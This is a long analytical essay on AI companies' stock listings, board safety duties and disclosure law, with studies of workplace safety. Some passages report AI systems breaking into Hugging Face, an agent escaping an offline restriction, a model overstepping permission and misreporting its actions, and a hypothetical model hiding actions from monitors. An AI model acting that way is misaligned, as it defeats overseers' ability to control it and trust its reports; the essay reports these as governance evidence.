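Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated getting models to do what people intend as an ordinary problem. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

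The wording partly supports him. Anthropic attributed the existential danger to systems that "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy, but it didn't say who might allow them to, and Anthropic itself is an obvious candidate. The warnings that journalists quoted also gave no probability of disaster, although Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, had put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. An investor would want to know that a member of the company's own safety staff thought the risk was that high, even though the law doesn't oblige a company to report one employee's estimate and nobody has a reliable way to check it.

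Mowshowitz also describes S-1 filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate, with a few parts that matter. That makes his two complaints easier to reconcile, since a company can write 93 pages of warnings and still say too little about the largest risk. David Hsu, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, took the warnings more seriously. He told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety, and that this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

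Other critics suspect that the disclosures are advertising. IT之家 notes that a prospectus promotes a company as well as disclosing its risks, so a claim to be close to self-improving AI may be sales talk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already called the AI laboratories' fears a "distraction". The suspicion fits the passage on AI research best, because Anthropic's core plan depends on models that build better models. By announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic also told investors that the plan was working.

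Other passages are hard to explain as publicity. In them, a company admits that it has missed accelerations in its own research, can't fully trust its safety tests and may have trouble insuring itself. These admissions give investors no reason to pay more for the company, and a company that only wanted publicity could have warned about dangerously powerful models without them.

The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that Anthropic's prospectus deserves more trust than its earlier warnings because the company is legally liable for what the prospectus says. According to the article, talking about existential risk had for five years done the company very little harm and helped it stand out from competitors.

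Companies mostly face liability for saying too little about a risk. An investor who sells because of an exaggerated warning, and then watches the price rise, is unlikely to win a lawsuit over it. So the threat of lawsuits makes it less likely that Anthropic hid a danger it knew about, but does little to discourage it from exaggerating.

The claim about AI research is different because it also describes what the company can do, so investors could try to sue over an exaggeration as well as an omission. That risk makes the 10 November determination more credible than the broad warnings about humanity.

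### Whether investors learn from risk factors

Researchers have tested whether risk factor sections inform investors, mostly by studying annual reports. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) measured how much companies wrote in these sections after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Share prices also reflected the disclosures, so investors apparently paid some attention to them.

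Detail in risk factors seems to help investors. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count the names, places, dates and amounts in each company's risk factors, relative to their length. The stock market reacted more strongly to more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to judge how risky those companies were. These findings suggest that Anthropic's sentence about an attack on 30 targets in September 2025 is more useful to investors than a page on what AI might do to humanity.

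Investors often miss changes in wording. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. Buying shares in companies that had barely changed their text and betting against those that had changed it earned risk-adjusted returns of up to 1.88% a month. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, and investors seem to have noticed the changes only months later, when the bad news arrived.

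Anthropic made the same sort of edit when it replaced "may imminently meet" with a determination that it had met the threshold. Buyers had eight days to find the change before the company set its price. Newmoney put the prospectus at 240,000 words, which is almost 17 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. A large fund can use software to compare two versions in seconds, but many individual buyers would have depended on a journalist to spot the change.

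In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses*, Hanley and Hoberg (2010) compared each prospectus with earlier ones to separate standard language from original text. Companies with more original text in their prospectuses set offering prices closer to what the market would pay on the first day. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offering price despite its unusual warnings, but one offering can't show much for or against this pattern, especially one with so much demand.

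All four studies measure how well disclosure helps investors value shares, and none tests whether it makes a product safer. A fund manager might read the warnings about extinction, conclude that extinction would ruin every other investment equally, and buy the shares anyway. The same manager might well hesitate over a break-in that went unnoticed for seven months, because customers could leave Anthropic for a competitor.

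## Whether boards can and do put safety before money

A warning in a prospectus protects people only if someone at the company acts on it. Directors have the authority to act, and Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets them give up a great deal of money for safety but very rarely requires it. Much therefore depends on what directors do when the chief executive, the staff or the investors want something else. The record from 2023 to 2026 gives less reason than the law does to expect that they will put safety first.

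### How much freedom directors have

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves before deciding, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were helping the company. A shareholder who sues must rebut this presumption with facts, such as that most of the directors stood to profit personally or were grossly careless. Otherwise the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise. Most Delaware companies also have charter clauses that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but these clauses can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith. SpaceX's directors have similar protection in Texas, which wrote the rule into its statutes in 2025.

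Directors of an ordinary corporation must still aim to benefit shareholders, even if the benefit is distant. In 2010 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, struck down a measure that the founders of the website Craigslist had used against eBay, a minority shareholder. The founders had defended it as a way to preserve Craigslist's culture of public service, but the court held that a for-profit company couldn't make that its goal at shareholders' expense. A board that delayed a dangerous model could usually avoid this problem by giving a commercial reason, for example that few customers want software that breaks into other people's computers.

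Directors have much less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by turning down an offer as high as Musk's, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. A listing doesn't usually transfer control, so directors have more freedom over its timing.

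A public benefit corporation's directors don't need a commercial reason to put safety before money. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to balance different interests but doesn't set how much weight each should get. They meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

That test protects almost any serious decision, including one that favours profit. Courts have had few chances to apply it to a large company, because the few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

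Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion, so only a handful of investors could have sued. At Anthropic's offering price, about 24,100 shares would have been enough.

A listing therefore lets many more people challenge how the board balances safety and profit, including shareholders who want more caution. Courts would still apply the same lenient test to the board's decisions. People who own no shares can't sue under the section, even if the company's model has injured them, because the directors owe them no duty based on the public benefit.

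### The duty to watch for danger

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but directors can also do harm by failing to monitor the company. The duty to monitor comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after its staff broke the law on payments to doctors. As Delaware's courts now apply it, shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or that they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* thought this was possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

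For two decades, shareholders rarely succeeded in suing directors for failing to oversee a company. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. Executives had received test results showing listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the factories. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring executives to report such results. The court held that the board of a company that makes only ice cream must monitor whether the ice cream is safe to eat.

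The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the case proceed. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the Blue Bell case settled for $60 million. No court had found the directors liable in either case.

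A frontier developer resembles both companies, because one dangerous product could kill people and ruin the business. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board committee on safety, so a claim that nobody on the board oversaw safety would probably fail. A claim that directors ignored a clear warning would be more plausible, especially after a first serious incident.

The duty is weaker for dangers that don't involve breaking the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product had given Russian hackers a way into its customers' systems. The shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke the law or that its directors acted in bad faith, and the court was reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Directors who knowingly let executives ignore an AI company's published safety framework, however, would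 be tolerating a violation of California's SB 53, so that law may have more effect through this duty than through its $1 million fines.

### A listing delayed by six months

Suppose a private AI developer plans to list in March, selling $50 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1 trillion before the sale. In January its testers find that the newest model sometimes hides its actions from the staff who monitor it. The board postpones the listing until September, when a weaker market values the company at only $800 billion. To raise the same $50 billion, the existing shareholders now have to give up more of the company:

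March: 50 ÷ (1,000 + 50) = 4.8%

September: 50 ÷ (800 + 50) = 5.9%

The extra 1.1% is worth about $9.5 billion at the September valuation. A shareholder might claim her portion of the whole $200 billion fall, but she would probably have lost that money after a March listing too, unless she had sold before the fall.

| Who sues | Theory | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
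| Shareholder who wanted to list in March | The directors were careless, or served outsiders | Very poor prospects | Even worse, and needs the minimum stake to challenge the balance |
| Investor with a contractual right to a listing by a set date | Breach of contract | Good, if the contract is clear | The same |
| Shareholder who thinks six months is too short | The directors ignored a danger | Very poor, unless they knowingly let the company break the law | Very poor, though she can also challenge the balance |
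| Member of the public | The directors neglected public safety | None under corporate law | None under corporate law |

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholder who wanted to list in March would almost certainly lose a lawsuit over the delay. She would normally have to sue on the company's behalf, which means either asking the board to bring the case or showing that too many directors have conflicts of interest for the board to consider it fairly. These directors read the evaluation and gained nothing by waiting. They could also point out that selling shares without disclosing the result might have led to a Section 11 lawsuit. Her chances would improve if the minutes showed that the directors hadn't read the evidence, or that they believed the delay would never benefit shareholders.

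In a public benefit corporation, even that admission might not matter, because the directors are allowed to consider the safety of people who own no shares. While the company was private, the shareholder would also need a 2% stake, worth $16 billion or more, to challenge how the directors balanced safety against profit. She could wait until September and sue with $2 million of stock, but the lenient test would still apply.

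The strongest legal claim against a board that delays a listing is based on contract rather than directors' duties. Large investors sometimes negotiate a right to force a listing, or to receive extra shares if the company hasn't listed by a certain date. A court would generally enforce these rights however good the board's reasons for waiting. A board that wants to be free to delay should therefore be careful about granting them when the company raises money.

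The same protections would also shield directors from a shareholder who wanted a longer delay. A pension fund might argue that the model endangered every other company in its portfolio, but in 2024 the Court of Chancery rejected a similar argument from a Meta shareholder. It held that directors of an ordinary corporation owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of the whole market. A public benefit corporation's directors could consider the wider damage and still decide that six months was enough.

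If the board had listed the company in March anyway, a court might have examined its decision more closely. Directors who sell shares in an offering have a personal reason to go ahead. If most of the board were selling, the business judgment rule might not protect the directors, and they might have to prove that the decision was fair. At Anthropic, only two of the seven directors were founders who planned to sell stock in the offering, so their planned sales alone wouldn't have removed the protection.

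The law almost certainly allows a board to choose a costly delay for safety. Directors have more reason to worry that they will lose their seats, or that staff and investors will make the decision impossible to carry out.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had even more legal freedom than directors of a public benefit corporation have. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and OpenAI had warned its investors that the mission came before their profits. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

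Helen Toner, one of the four, gave examples in a podcast interview the following May. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported another in *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found the panel had approved only one. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial in 2026, former directors also testified that they had been misled, according to Fortune (2026).

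If these accounts are right, OpenAI's executives, like Blue Bell's, knew things about safety that their directors didn't. But OpenAI's directors had noticed, and they used a board's strongest power by firing the CEO.

The directors prepared badly for the reaction. They told Microsoft, the largest investor, only minutes before the announcement, and they gave the staff almost no explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. The staff also had money at stake, since investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

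WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal and that concerns about product safety hadn't prompted the decision. OpenAI has cited that finding against Toner, but the two accounts are compatible. The directors dismissed Altman because they had decided they couldn't rely on what he told them, not to stop a particular model. That would also have made it hard to judge whether any model was safe.

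In a paper described by Fortune, the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-authors call this kind of failure the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and his co-authors warn that such directors may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. In 2021, for example, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept the ice cream on sale there.

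OpenAI's board tried to get control of its chief executive and left him stronger. Fried thinks the restructuring of October 2025 didn't solve the underlying problem. The directors might have kept more support if they had documented their complaints, lined up a successor and explained themselves to the staff, so the episode doesn't show that every board would lose such a fight.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

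The new board soon faced pressure over the nonprofit's control. Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. That December the board proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

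In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors reversed the most contested part of their restructuring plan and kept the nonprofit in control. Bret Taylor, the chair, attributed the decision to those talks and to discussions with civic leaders. The board had always had the power to protect the nonprofit, but it first proposed something closer to what investors wanted and changed course only when public officials were in a position to object. This is fairly good evidence that outside authority can strengthen a board, but weaker evidence that this board would have resisted investors on its own.

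Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked the court to remove both men and order repayment of up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* put the sum at $150 billion and reported that he also wanted to undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI answered that his donations came without conditions and that he had proposed a for-profit company under his own control. It also accused him of trying to sabotage a competitor to xAI.

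On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected all of Musk's claims solely because he had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately.

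Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The status of that appeal is unclear. International Business Times reported that a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, had reached the Ninth Circuit over the summer.

The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict neither cleared nor condemned the company's directors, but it did remove an obstacle to going public. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told The Free Press Journal that it took "a worst-case scenario off the table", and three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had submitted its confidential draft prospectus.

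### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic's board faced a different kind of choice, because it could loosen a promise before keeping it became expensive. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause.

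The version that took effect on 24 February dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, where commercial pressure would be strongest.

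Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need its agreement. If Anthropic followed its rules, the board approved the new version, but the policy doesn't record the directors' votes or the trustees' advice, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected. A record of how the directors handled the decision would be particularly useful because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is married to Daniela Amodei, a board member.

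The new policy also leaves most decisions about models to executives. The chief executive and the scaling officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead, then share their decision with the board and the trust. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, suggests requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

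The one important exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. Directors could refuse when competition was pushing the company to accept more danger. But the rule applies only if the comparison with competitors "plays a major role", and executives write the report, so they have some influence over whether it does.

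In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that the trust could now request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and that the company had to brief it regularly. These powers help with the problem OpenAI's directors complained about in 2023, since trustees who can request outside reviews depend less on what executives tell them. An earlier April update clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

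In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as a breach of faith, and said the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they point out that a footnote in the old policy would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would probably break.

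They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit how capable its models were, because crossing a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Later events give this some support. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required stronger security before the company could continue. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have disclosed the finding under that policy, but by November doing so had much less serious consequences for the company.

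The change came about 14 weeks before Anthropic submitted its first draft prospectus. An unconditional duty to stop work on its main product would have made the company's shares harder to sell, so the board had a financial reason to approve the change in addition to its stated reason. The dates alone can't show which reason mattered more. The law did little to prevent the change, because the policy is voluntary and Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate framework.

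### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

The most recent evidence comes from OpenAI. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company announced in August that, for safety reasons, it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It isn't clear that the board had much to do with the pause.

On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more safeguards.

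No board committee could have met in 15 minutes. Directors can only make sure beforehand that someone on duty has the authority to stop a run, and ask afterwards why stopping it took more than two hours. OpenAI hasn't made public whether its directors did either. After July, they could hardly say they had no warning. If they ignored the danger and a later escape did serious damage, shareholders would have a much stronger claim that the board failed in its oversight than before the first attack, particularly if the company had also broken a safety law.

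A week after that pause began, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authority and communicating what it did. Mint reported that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its own actions.

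The decision had a commercial cost. The model had become more persistent on difficult tasks, which makes an AI agent more useful to customers, and OpenAI was trying to keep that persistence without the overreach. OpenAI also announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, when companies usually like to have something new to sell. But shelving one version cost OpenAI much less than leaving the market would have. It already sold GPT-6 Astra and had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

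Executives probably made the decision. Jain, who explained it publicly, is an employee and not a director, and the published accounts don't mention a vote by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, company leaders decide after getting advice from an internal safety group, and the board committee oversees them. The committee may still have reviewed the test results, or even privately demanded the decision.

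Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, wouldn't tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Its silence is therefore normal, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the committee has always agreed with the executives or has stopped several models.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit for what he called a "seemingly unilateral decision", but he found it worrying that a private company had that decision to make. His objection would also apply to a board vote, although a vote would at least mean that people who didn't run the business had agreed.

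### Decisions made before a listing

None of these boards answered to public shareholders at the time. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it had a confidential draft prospectus with the SEC, so that decision is the closest to a test of listing pressure. But Altman had said 16 days earlier that the company wouldn't list in 2026. No offering date depended on the model, and the executives didn't have to explain a missing product to investors during a roadshow. We can't tell from this case whether they would have made the same decision a week before a share sale.

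The cases show that financial pressure can sway a board long before a listing. OpenAI's employees had a share sale to protect in 2023, and its investors had written deadlines into their contracts by 2025. In both years the directors had a legal right to hold out. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". The 2023 board failed that test because its decision didn't last, while OpenAI's executives passed an easier one in 2026.

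A better test would be a case where directors blocked the release of a profitable model that executives wanted to release. If that has happened at OpenAI or Anthropic, neither company has made it public. The evidence may eventually come from shareholders, who can ask to inspect a Delaware company's board minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, but it still generally covers minutes and materials given to directors. Blue Bell's shareholders used such records to show how little its directors had heard about listeria, but only after three people had died.

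## Whether a stock listing changes how a company treats safety

Altman thinks a listing would make caution harder, while Anthropic's founders think they can take money from public investors and stay careful. No AI developer has traded publicly for long enough to show who is right. The best evidence comes from older industries, where researchers have counted injuries, safety violations and patents at listed and private companies. Much of this research supports Altman's worry, but listed companies also seem to respond more to outside scrutiny than private ones do.

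Comparing a company before and after its listing can mislead, because companies often choose to list just after a success, when some decline would probably follow anyway. Profits tend to fall after an IPO, for example, but they also fall at companies that planned one and called it off. The more careful studies therefore compare companies that listed with similar ones that didn't, or follow the same workplace as its owners change.

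### Injuries and earnings forecasts

A listed company's share price can fall sharply when the company narrowly misses analysts' earnings forecasts. eBay's share price fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects to fall a cent short can try to close the gap by making staff work faster or by putting off training and maintenance.

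*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined federal injury records, using 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 American companies between 2002 and 2011. Companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Magelssen (2017), in a university news release, put the difference at roughly 12%. The companies with more injuries had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending.

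The study can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries. But if struggling companies had less safe workplaces for other reasons, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had high injury rates too, and they didn't.

A few weeks of safety testing might be the easiest spending for an AI developer to cut. But the study compares listed companies with each other, so it offers little evidence about private companies with demanding investors. OpenAI's managers were telling staff to put revenue first while the company was still private, and they could feel similar pressure to managers at a listed company with a forecast to meet.

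Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 and took off the stock market. They compared 395 of these companies' workplaces with 1,583 similar ones in the same industries, over the four years before and after each buyout.

Before the buyouts, the companies had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Afterwards, injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the comparison group, a drop of 11% to 15%. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found serious violations less often, so the companies probably hadn't just stopped reporting injuries.

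After private equity buyouts, injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders had traded often. This fits the idea that impatient shareholders had made workplaces less safe, though Cohn and colleagues call that conclusion speculative. A former private equity executive told them that buyers sometimes expected earnings to fall for two years after a purchase, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

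Besides delisting the shares, however, a buyout gives the new owner control of the whole company, and executives described much closer monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's private investors can't oversee the company this way, because they hold minority stakes and the foundation chooses the directors. OpenAI may therefore gain less from being private than the bought-out companies did.

### Rare disasters in coal mines

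The AI accidents that people fear most are rare and very large, unlike most workplace injuries, which are sprains, cuts and falls. The closest evidence on rare accidents comes from *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It covers 4,257 American coal mines and their 1,411 owners, 68 of which were listed at some point. It compares the same mine before and after it came under a listed owner, either because a listed company bought it or because its existing owner went public.

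Government inspectors rate each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. After a mine came under the ownership of a publicly traded company, violations rated unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%. More dangerous violations didn't rise significantly, and neither did the total once the researchers adjusted for the size of the mine and its owner.

Public ownership also increased deaths by about 0.097 per mine per year, or roughly one more death a year for every ten mines. The average mine had 0.022 deaths a year, or one a year for every 45 mines. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because deaths were so rare, but an increase remained when the researchers counted only accidents that killed one miner.

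The mines also produced 13.2% more coal per hour of work. Gilje and Wittry estimate that this added about $3.19 million a year to the average mine's profit. Violations increased mainly at the mines where productivity had risen most. Managers seem to have accepted a small chance of disaster in return for more coal.

All of this happened in years when coal prices fell. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders couldn't tell whether low prices or bad management had reduced profits, so managers took risks to keep profits up. An AI developer whose revenue is falling short would face a similar temptation to shorten its safety tests.

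Private AI developers may lack the local ties that seem to have made private mines safer. Public ownership made a difference only at mines near the company's headquarters, which suggests that private owners took more care when the miners were their neighbours. A sovereign wealth fund that invests in OpenAI has no such tie to the people OpenAI's models might harm.

The victims differ too. A mine owner with a bad safety record may have to pay higher wages, as well as fines and compensation, but an AI developer may never have to pay for much of the harm it does to outsiders. An AI developer, whether listed or private, could therefore be more tempted than a coal company to take risks that rarely lead to harm.

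### When outside scrutiny helps

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) reports the main contrary finding, that listed companies had fewer injuries than comparable private ones. The raw averages in its online appendix are 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. For injuries serious enough to keep people off work or restrict what they could do, the rates are nearly the same, at 4.9 for listed companies and 5.0 for private ones.

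Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the press and regulators. Journalists wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and inspectors made more unscheduled visits to these companies and imposed larger penalties on them. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

Gilje and Wittry found something similar in mines. When the regulator closed or moved an inspection office, leaving its inspectors much further away, violations rose at mines with listed owners but not at privately owned ones. Listed companies in both studies seem to have behaved better partly because they were being monitored.

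The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. When Gilje and Wittry compared the same mines over time, they found no significant difference in ordinary injuries between public and private owners. A listed company could have fewer of the everyday accidents that reporters and inspectors notice while taking more of the risks that seldom lead to an accident. If AI developers behave this way, a listing would reduce embarrassing product failures but increase the chance of a catastrophe.

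Analysts might also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2022), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, and more discussion of safety on those companies' earnings calls. This seems to conflict with the buyout study, where injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed. Analysts may both press managers for earnings and ask them about accidents, and do more of whichever matters more to their clients. Investors reportedly showed little interest in Anthropic's governance before it listed, so I expect analysts to ask it mostly about earnings.

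Reporting requirements also seem to matter. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that reported to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Gilje and Wittry cite 2017 research by Christensen and colleagues, which found that these mines became safer and less productive. The mine regulator already published much of this information, so repeating it to investors apparently changed how managers behaved. Requiring AI developers to list their incidents in quarterly reports might therefore improve safety, even if they had already described those incidents on their websites.

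American law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, but nobody yet inspects AI developers this way. Far more journalists cover Anthropic and OpenAI than cover a coal mine, but they can't see a model deceiving its operators inside the company, so public attention is strongest after something has gone wrong.

### Research, staff and money

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, dealt most carefully with the problem that companies choose when to list. He compared companies that completed an IPO with those that filed but withdrew. Because companies may withdraw for reasons connected to their research, he used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after filing. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but shouldn't affect the quality of its research years later, so it roughly approximates random assignment.

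Andrews (2013), an article from Stanford's business school, describes data on nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003. Going public reduced the novelty of companies' inventions by about 40% over five years, measured by how often later patents cited theirs, but didn't change the number of patents. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents from those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies also bought more technology from outside.

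It's hard to say whether a shift to more conventional research after an IPO would help or harm AI safety. It could slow the development of dangerous capabilities, or it could reduce funding for safety research that might take ten years to produce results. Staff departures are more worrying. Inventors may leave after an IPO partly because they have become rich, and a safety researcher at Anthropic could leave for the same reason once she can sell her shares.

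One of Bernstein's results favours founder control. Andrews reported that the decline was much larger at companies where the chief executive didn't also chair the board, which usually means he has less protection from the market. But this measure is crude, since it would class Dario Amodei as exposed because his sister chairs Anthropic's board, although public shareholders can't remove either of them. And the protected executives kept their research more ambitious, which could make an AI developer less safe.

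Private companies also seem to invest more. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) found that listed American companies invested substantially less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. The data on private companies covered around 300,000 company-years from 2001 to 2011, according to *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia* (Asker and Ljungqvist).

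Safety testing is a kind of investment, since a company pays for it now and benefits later, if at all. But the comparison between listed and private companies assumes that the private ones have a few patient owners, so the finding probably applies much better to a family firm than to OpenAI, which still depends on new investors.

A listing also brings in cash, which can make a company safer. Cohn and Wardlaw argue in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies have to pay for safety like any other investment, so safety can suffer when money is short. On that evidence, the $79 billion Anthropic received from its offering should help make it safer.

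Strong demand can have the opposite effect. Charles, Johnson and colleagues studied American metals mines and found that injuries and safety violations rose with metal prices, because time spent on safety meant giving up more valuable production. Injuries fell when a mine received extra cash without a rise in the price of its metal. Anthropic has both extra cash and customers who want new models quickly. Demand for AI might therefore affect safety more than the listing does, and private developers face the same demand.

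### The first AI companies to list

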